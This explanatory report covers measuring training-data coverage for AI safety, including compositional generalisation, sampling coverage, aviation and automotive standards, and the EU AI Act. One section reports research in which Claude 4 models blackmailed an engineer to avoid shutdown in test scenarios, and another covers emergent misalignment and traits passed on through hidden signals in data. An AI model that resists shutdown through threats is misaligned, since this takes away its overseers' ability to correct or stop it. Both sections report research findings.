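Cosine similarity is 1 for two embeddings that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) uses it to compare 16 responses from a model to the same prompt, and developers can apply the same calculation to training data.

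The score hardly changes when topics disappear. Suppose a large dataset has $m$ equally common topics, and the cosine is 1 between texts on the same topic and 0 between texts on different topics. Then $D$ is about $1 - 1/m$, so a dataset with 100 topics scores 0.99. Deleting 90 of the topics lowers the score only to 0.90.

Comparing the data with a target set is more informative. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* used a classifier to tell test prompts from training prompts by their embeddings. Given a random prompt from each, the classifier correctly told which was which between 96.4% and 99.8% of the time across three test collections, compared with 50.3% for prompts from two parts of the training set. The training set therefore differs from all three collections, but the classifier may be detecting differences in wording or layout rather than a subject missing from the training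 set.

### Combinations of known parts

A language model can sometimes handle a new request by combining pieces it learned separately. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines how far a dataset supports one way of doing this. Two fragments of text are *functionally k-equivalent* if they occur in at least $k$ identical contexts and always lead to the same result. The *k-coverage* of a dataset is the set of all inputs reachable from a training example by swapping equivalent fragments.

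For example, suppose the training data give the same population and river for "the capital of France" and "the city with the Eiffel Tower". The two phrases are then equivalent for $k = 2$. If the data also name the mayor of the capital of France, a question about the mayor of the city with the Eiffel Tower is covered, even if that question appears nowhere in the data.

To test the idea, Chang and colleagues trained small language models on invented tasks with 50 symbols. One random table turned two input symbols into a hidden intermediate symbol, and a second table turned that symbol and a third input symbol into the answer. Accuracy on inputs outside the coverage stayed at chance (one in 50) however long training continued. Among covered inputs, those with more supporting contexts were easier to learn. For $k = 1$, 5,000 training examples were enough to cover every test input built from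 familiar steps, but the models needed about 20,000 to master the task.

The number of examples needed grew as a power of the number of symbols. The measured exponent for this task was 2.26, so doubling the number of symbols took about $2^{2.26} \approx 4.8$ times as much data. Increasing the model from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters did not change the exponent. A task with one more step had an exponent of 2.58, which fell to 1.76 when the models learned to write out the intermediate symbols.

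A test can overstate this kind of generalisation. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained models on sequences of six text operations, such as sorting letters or keeping only the vowels. Models that gave only the final result appeared to handle new sequences, but mostly when a new sequence had the same overall effect as one from training. When the researchers removed these overlaps, accuracy fell almost to zero. Accuracy also fell as the operations' positions and neighbours in the test differed more from those in training, even for models that wrote out every step. A dataset can therefore contain every operation but still miss some of the positions and neighbours each one can have.

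These were mostly small models trained from scratch, so the results do not set a limit on large ones. Real language also gives models other ways to reach a right answer. Chang and colleagues mention general properties, such as addition giving the same sum in either order, and operations that a model can reuse at several steps. Breaking a problem up can also help. In *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* (2025), a model that had seen only two-step facts failed on three-step ones, but succeeded when the researchers split each into two questions of two steps each.

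### Coverage as a property of a model

Researchers also use "coverage" to mean how much probability a pretrained model gives to good responses. This determines the success of best-of-N sampling, which draws $N$ responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. It probably matters for reinforcement learning too, since training can reward a good response only if the model sometimes produces it.

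Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, compare the model with a reference distribution, usually the one that produced the training data. Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the reference probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\hat\pi(y \mid x)$ the model's. For random prompts, with responses drawn from the reference, the coverage profile is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = P\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

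This metric is the share of reference responses that are at least $N$ times less likely under the model than under the reference. Despite its name, it measures a shortfall, so lower is better.

Suppose every question has one right response, the reference always gives that response, and a program can recognise it. Model A gives the right response a probability of 2% on every question. Model B gives it a probability of 50% on nine out of ten questions and one in a billion on the rest.

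| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| $\mathrm{Cov}_{300}$ | 0% | 10% |
| Questions solved with one sample | 2% | 45% |
| Questions solved with the best of 300 | 99.8% | 90.0% |

Pretraining reduces the divergence, and by that measure B is better. But with 300 samples, A solves nearly everything, because its right responses are uncommon but never too rare to turn up in that many samples. Chen and colleagues found a similar disagreement between the two measures in models trained on a graph-reasoning task. The divergence kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse, and coverage better predicted success with many samples.

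Their main theorem concerns the model that best fits the training data, out of a set of candidates that includes the true distribution. With high probability, that model's shortfall is below a limit that falls as the number of training examples grows. The limit doesn't depend directly on the length of the responses, whereas the divergence can grow in proportion to it. One part of the limit also falls as $N$ grows, and the other part reflects missing mass. If a response with a probability of one in 10,000 never occurs in the data, the model may give it a probability of zero, which makes the divergence infinite but the shortfall only 0.01%.

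This kind of coverage is a property of the model rather than the dataset, since two versions saved during the same training run can have different values. Developers usually cannot calculate it exactly because they do not know the reference probabilities. They also still need to check the dataset, because Chen and colleagues' theorem assumes that the training distribution includes good responses to the task. This assumption is harder to satisfy for long tasks. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) notes that the chance of a fully correct solution shrinks exponentially with length. If a model gets each of 100 steps right 90% of the time, that chance is about 0.003%.

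A model with a small shortfall can still be unsafe. If it gives a harmful response once in a thousand attempts, someone who draws 1,000 responses has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful response.

### Data meant to teach safe conduct

Developers cannot train an assistant on every situation in which it might cause harm, so they choose some and rely on the model to generalise. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where this generalisation failed. In fictional test scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent a shutdown. Most of their safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, but in the tests they acted on their own with software tools. The researchers concluded that this difference was largely responsible for the blackmail. They suggest that where safety data are sparse, a model falls back on what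 it learned in pretraining, which includes science fiction about hostile AI.

They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests, covering blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime:

| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, in which the model acts properly | 30 million | 15% |
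| Similar scenarios, with more reasoning about ethics in the responses | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour in almost the same situations as the tests had only a small effect. Adding reasons to the examples helped much more. The advice dataset was the least similar to the tests, because in it the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. Yet training on it matched the best result with a small fraction of the data, and the resulting model also did best on a broader assessment of behaviour.

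The researchers built the advice dataset from Claude's constitution, a document that sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. They divided it into sections, and for each one Claude wrote a difficult situation, answered it, and then rewrote the answer to fit the constitution better. Without the rewrite, misbehaviour rose to 19%. Both versions of the data cover the same situations, so a measure of situation coverage would score them equally and miss the difference that mattered most. Anthropic likewise says it explains its reasons in the constitution because models need to apply broad principles in new situations.

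Variety also helped, though less: Kutasov and colleagues saw a small but significant improvement when they added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to chat exercises without changing the users' requests. This evidence comes from the models' own developer and a limited set of tests. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) reports that training guard models, which check other models for misconduct, on more varied data reliably improved their detection of scheming. For some other problems, it barely changed detection or even made it worse.

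Agents may need denser training data to learn to act safely than to learn to do a task. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor and colleagues, 2026) describes agents trained to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. One agent flew a simulated drone, and another was a language model that worked with customer records. The agents found both teachers about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but had considerably more trouble imitating the safe one on new tasks. The paper also proves, for a simple class of control problems, that the best action can change faster from one task to the next when it has to be safe. In the earlier guarantee based on distance, this means a larger $L_g$, so the training tasks must lie closer together to keep the same limit on error.

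### Effects outside the subject of the data

Fine-tuning a model on one subject can change how it behaves on others. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each example, a user asked for help with code, and the response was code with a security flaw and no comment. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

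Betley and colleagues then asked the model eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used another model to rate the harm in its answers. About 20% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. Some answers stated that AIs should enslave humans. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. They call this effect emergent misalignment.

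Training on secure code did not cause it, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for flaws, for example for teaching. The responses in the two insecure datasets were identical, so checking the responses alone could not distinguish the harmful dataset from the harmless one. The researchers think this is because the apparent intention behind the responses matters as well as their content.

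The effect is not limited to code. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning the open model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that the effect varies between questions, and that the model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts the results. Betley and colleagues got more misaligned answers when they asked the model to format its answers as Python code, so similarity to the training data still matters even when the subject is different.

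In a taxonomy of topics, all 6,000 coding examples fall under programming, so they leave the coverage of medicine and politics unchanged, even though they can change how the model answers questions about either. This undermines the four-premise argument from coverage to safe behaviour, which assumes that a model's conduct in a region results from the examples in that region. Similarly, the examples in Anthropic's advice dataset improved conduct in situations that the dataset did not contain.

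Removing visibly harmful examples may not prevent such effects. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model generate sequences of numbers, then deleted every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still make another model misaligned. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) argues more generally that models can develop unsafe behaviour from safe data.

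Diluting harmful data does not always work either. Betley and colleagues cite a study in which insecure code caused emergent misalignment only when it made up at least 75% of the examples. But Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can strengthen a harmful effect. Developers therefore need to test the model trained on the full mixture, including on subjects absent from the fine-tuning data, and repeat those tests whenever they change the mixture.

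## What standards and law ask for, and how measures fared in trials

The EU's AI Act, EASA's guidance for aviation and the international specification for AI in road vehicles all require developers to show that their data suit the intended use. None sets a minimum coverage figure, and much of this material is voluntary, in draft or not yet in force, so developers have to choose and defend their own measures.

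### Aviation

The most detailed requirements come from EASA, in its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024). The paper covers systems that assist people or share decisions with them. It lists objectives and suggests ways to meet them. It is not binding, but companies can use it to prepare for approval until formal rules exist. Four of its objectives concern coverage:

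| Objective | What the applicant has to do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| DA-04 | Write requirements for the data, including completeness, representativeness and the independence of the datasets | What the requirements should contain |
| DM-07 | Check the data against those requirements | Which method to use, and the pass mark |
| DM-08 | Confirm that the test data cover the whole ODD | What level of completeness is "necessary" |
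| LM-16 | Confirm that testing is complete, including "all pairs of ODD parameters" | How finely to divide each parameter |

EASA's phrase "all pairs of ODD parameters" could mean pairs of parameters or pairs of their values. VerticalCAS has five parameters and therefore ten pairs of parameters, which an engineer could check with ten plots. It has 19,280 pairs of values at the published bin widths. Neither reading is strict enough for VerticalCAS, because the danger depends on four parameters at once.

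To assess the completeness of data, EASA suggests dividing the input space into boxes and counting the data points in each, but it doesn't specify the size of the boxes or the number of points. The German Aerospace Center's cell counts for VerticalCAS are a more exact version of this method. EASA also suggests principal component analysis, which projects the data onto the two or three directions in which they vary most. The points should fill the resulting plot evenly, and an empty area may indicate a gap. But a projection can hide gaps too. For example, points on the surface of a sphere fill a disc when projected onto a plane, even if there are none inside the sphere.

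An evenly filled plot can also conflict with representativeness. EASA expects a representative dataset to contain independent samples from "the right distribution". Real encounters between aircraft concentrate at small differences in altitude, so a representative dataset has to contain this cluster, even though it would look like a fault in the plot. A large enough dataset can satisfy both requirements. If one record in 10,000 falls in the rarest box and that box needs 30, a representative dataset needs about 300,000 independent records.

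EASA accepts standard statistical tests for the proportions of simple factors such as altitude, but warns that these tests may be too shallow for images, because nobody can list every possible background. For images, EASA describes a program that estimates how likely a dataset is to come from the intended distribution. Developers check the program on datasets from inside and outside that distribution, so they still have to think of suitable examples from outside it.

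Another objective, LM-04, requires a limit on how much worse a model could perform in use than in development. One formula in the concept paper gives this limit for $n$ training examples, with probability $1-\delta$:

$$\text{gap} < \sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2n/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a family of models can fit. If $d$ were only 1,000, SMIRK's 111,000 training images would limit the gap to 22 percentage points with 95% probability. Reducing that limit to one point would take about 124 million images. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose for neural networks unless developers have an unreasonable amount of data. Developers can get a tighter limit from a large, separate test set, but it applies only to inputs from the same distribution as that set.

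EASA began turning this guidance into rules on 10 November 2025 with a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that the consultation would last three months and that a second proposal in 2026 would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. A paper EASA (2026) prepared for a September conference of aviation authorities mentions neither a second proposal nor a final decision on the first.

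In June, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, rule-based AI and systems that operate without a person present. EASA looks to industry for much of the technical detail, and expects industry standards to guide the choice of ODD parameters and refine the data requirements. The European body EUROCAE and the engineering society SAE have been developing a joint process standard, ED-324/ARP6983, which was still in preparation when EASA published its 2024 paper.

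### Road vehicles

ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle has broken, such as a detector mistaking a shadow for a pedestrian. It classifies scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or harmless. Developers have to reduce the risk from known and unknown hazardous scenarios to an acceptable level. They set their own criteria for what is acceptable and have to justify them. A list of empty cells helps with scenarios that someone can describe. For unknown scenarios, developers need other evidence, such as randomly sampled driving or an estimate of the missing mass.

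ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is a "publicly available specification", a type of document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard. It requires developers to derive dataset requirements from safety requirements, check the data against them, and analyse how flaws in the data could lead to harm. It doesn't prescribe a coverage measure or a pass mark. WMG's *Guidance proposal for AI Dataset Assessment for Automated Driving Systems* (2025) proposes more specific guidance for the UN forum that writes vehicle regulations.

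### Data quality and EU law

ISO/IEC 5259-2, also from 2024, defines measures of data quality for machine learning in any industry. It treats completeness, balance, diversity and representativeness as separate characteristics, as does the *Data quality management guidebook* (2025) from Japan's AI Safety Institute. Most of the ISO standard's completeness measures count missing values, records or labels. SMIRK's training set could score 100% on these without containing a child, because images that were never made leave no blank fields to count. Another measure, value occurrence completeness, compares how often a value occurs with how often developers expect it. It would reveal the absence of children if developers had recorded how many they expected.

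Article 10 of the AI Act requires the data behind high-risk systems to be relevant, "sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose. Providers must also examine the data for harmful bias, take account of the setting where people will use the system, and identify gaps that prevent compliance. The Act does not define "sufficiently" or specify how to measure completeness.

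These duties do not yet apply. An amendment moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. Article 10 will not apply directly to cars or aircraft, but the EU must take its requirements into account when writing rules for those industries. NPA 2025-07 is part of that work. A draft European standard, prEN 18284, is meant to give providers a more practical way to meet the requirements on dataset quality and governance. If the EU lists the final standard in its Official Journal, regulators will presume that a provider who follows it complies with the requirements it covers.

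| | EASA concept paper | ISO/PAS 8800 | ISO/IEC 5259-2 | AI Act, Article 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Judged against the requirements and the ODD | Judged against the dataset requirements | Mostly an absence of missing values, records and labels | "To the best extent possible" |
| Representativeness | Independent samples from "the right distribution" | Judged against the intended inputs | How well the data reflect the population of interest | "Sufficiently representative" |
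| Balance | No requirement for equal numbers, but developers must remove unwanted bias | Depends on the safety analysis | A separate characteristic with its own measures | No requirement for equal numbers, but providers must examine bias |
| Coverage threshold | None | None | None | None |
| Who decides what is sufficient | The applicant and expert reviewers, subject to approval | The developer, in the safety argument | The organisation using the standard | The provider, subject to any outside assessment and to regulators |

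### The MLEAP trials

EASA's paper repeatedly refers applicants to Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), an EU-funded research project. The project ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with a budget of €1.475 million, according to EASA's slides. Airbus Protect, the French national testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis produced its final report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (MLEAP Consortium, 2024). The report's fourth chapter reviews more than 80 references on completeness and representativeness, then tests the methods that seemed most suitable.

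The researchers first identified more than fifteen factors that affect how much data, and what kind, a system needs. They fall into three groups:

- technical requirements, such as the system's task, its autonomy and the performance expected of it
- steps in preparing the data, such as sampling, labelling and the creation of synthetic data
- other data properties, such as balance, relevance, diversity and how recent the data are

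These factors can conflict. A system that must give similar answers to similar inputs needs densely spaced data. One that must withstand unusual conditions needs more examples of rare events, which makes the dataset less representative. The MLEAP Consortium found no good way to measure some of the factors. For task difficulty, for instance, the closest substitute was how often human labellers agreed with each other.

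The report adopts EASA's definitions of unusual conditions, in which an edge case has a rare value for one ODD parameter and a corner case has rare values for at least two. The amount of data needed grows quickly when rare values are combined. If 1% of images show snow and 1% show dusk, and the two are independent, a random set of 10,000 images will contain about 100 of each but only about one of snow at dusk.

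The project tried its methods on small practice datasets, then on larger ones that the researchers knew well, and finally on three aviation tasks:

| Task | Data | Aim for the model | Result of the data assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for drones (ACAS Xu) | Tables with few variables | Reproduce existing lookup tables | Useful but indirect information |
| Inspection of aircraft for dents and lightning damage | Photographs | 95% accuracy | Useful but indirect information |
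| Transcription of air traffic control speech | Recordings with noise and several accents | At most 10% of words wrong | No helpful results from speech embeddings |

For tabular data, one method branches through combinations of feature values to find which contain 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the data. This reveals imbalances, but it suits only data with few variables. An entropy-based method measures how complex the samples are, because a complex region may need more examples than it has. A high score can help locate such regions, but it can't establish how many examples are enough. The researchers also used principal component analysis, ready-made software tools, a risk-based approach and two measures taken from inside trained networks.

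These two measures were neuron coverage and Mani and colleagues' method of checking how samples spread through a network's feature space. Part of that method checks whether every class has a similar number of samples. The MLEAP Consortium objects that this check favors balanced data even where the classes are not equally common in use. Balancing may not help the model either. The project tried two ways of correcting for unbalanced data in the collision-avoidance task, and neither clearly improved performance on unseen inputs.

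No method measured completeness or representativeness on its own, and none isolated the effect of even a few of the factors. The report calls the results "fuzzy" and says experts have to interpret them. This is partly because most of the tools were designed for other purposes, but more fundamentally because an objective measurement requires knowing everything that can occur in use and how often, which is rarely possible. The researchers dismissed few of the methods and found the results encouraging overall, but only as parts of a wider assessment. They thought the methods served classification tasks reasonably well and transcription much less well.

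Their recommended process starts from the ODD, which determines what data to collect, and then uses the trained model's errors to find what is still missing. Slice Tuner, a tool described in the report's review, uses errors in this way. It divides the data into groups and tracks how the model's error on each group falls as training examples are added. The error usually follows a power law, so developers can estimate how many examples are enough. Suppose a detector misses 20% of children with 100 training examples and 10% with 400. The miss rate is then inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so reaching 7% would take about 816. The estimate assumes the trend continues and the new examples are as varied as the old ones.

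Later trials measured the data more precisely than its effect on safety. The two German Aerospace Center studies of VerticalCAS turned EASA's suggestions into numbers, but neither tested whether a better score led to fewer wrong advisories. For cars, *Specifying Operational Design Domain in Autonomous Driving for Comprehensive Data Evaluation* introduces FODSE, a partly automated tool that uses AI models to turn ODD attributes into detailed specifications and look for them in two widely used driving datasets. The tool reduces the manual work of finding missing conditions, but it doesn't establish that a dataset has enough examples of the conditions it does contain.

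### A coverage claim for SMIRK

Since no standard provides a pass mark, an assurance case has to state exactly what its coverage figure means. The following claim uses the illustrative data requirement for SMIRK and assumes that the training set fills every combination it can:

> The training set contains at least one video sequence for 60 (37.5%) of the 160 required combinations of pedestrian appearance (eight kinds), crossing direction (two) and distance (ten). The other 100 are empty because the developers left five appearances, including the child and the construction worker, out of training. All images come from a simulator. The 37.5% figure does not account for the pedestrian's speed, angle or pose, or for any other unlisted factor, and it is not evidence that the detector finds these pedestrians. Evidence on detection is in the test report, which gives the numbers of independent scenes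 and missed pedestrians for each combination, and in the monitoring report, which gives the share of scenes in each combination that the safety monitor rejects.

The simulator counts as a known gap because EASA states that test data should ideally come from the real world, with synthetic data as a supplement. The only exception it states is for models that reproduce another, highly accurate model, as the VerticalCAS networks do.

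For the test report, the developers need 127 independent scenes per combination without a miss to show, with 99.99% confidence, that the detector meets its 7% limit on missed detections. They need such high confidence because they are testing 160 combinations. At 95% confidence, 42 scenes per combination would be enough, but a detector with a true miss rate of 7% everywhere would still pass in about eight combinations by luck. With 127 scenes, the chance of one or more such passes is about 1.6%. The tests must also use the exact version of the detector that the developers release, since retraining on the same data can change its behaviour.

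SMIRK's monitor can make a coverage gap more dangerous, because the car brakes only if the monitor accepts the image as similar to the training data. If the training set contains no children, the detector might still find a child correctly, but the monitor might reject the image and the car would not brake. The developers therefore have to test the detector and the monitor together and count every rejected pedestrian as a miss. After release, they should log the scenes that the monitor rejects, since frequent rejections in one kind of weather or place may reveal a factor that the developers didn't list.

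### Fixed thresholds or expert judgement

A fixed threshold is useful because an outside auditor can check it and a team under pressure cannot lower it after seeing the results. EASA warns against justifying a method after the fact. Aviation also has a successful precedent in DO-178C, which specifies the kinds of structural coverage each level of software needs.

Code coverage is a weaker precedent than it looks, because the source code determines which statements and decisions the tests must cover, while developers choose the cells of an operational design domain. SMIRK's training set fills 37.5% of the combinations in the claim above. If the developers replaced the eight appearances with "adult" and "child", it would fill 20 of 40, or 50%. If they left out appearance, it would fill all 20 remaining combinations. A legal minimum of 90% would therefore encourage developers to use the least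 informative description, the only one of the three that would meet it.

This is the main argument for expert judgement. An expert can see which gaps are dangerous and decide whether a factor belongs on the list. The MLEAP trials also support judging each case separately, as EASA does for completeness. But experts can share blind spots, and they may disagree, as when three groups of researchers chose three different domains for VerticalCAS. If the experts work for the developer, they may find it hard to reject a dataset that took a year to collect.

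Regulators could combine the two by prescribing a procedure instead of a percentage. Outside experts would set the factors, the cells and the permitted failure rate for each hazard in advance, and a formula would then give the number of tests. No equivalent formula exists for training data, so developers would have to measure how errors in each important group fall as they add examples. Someone who does not report to the project's manager would have to approve any exception.
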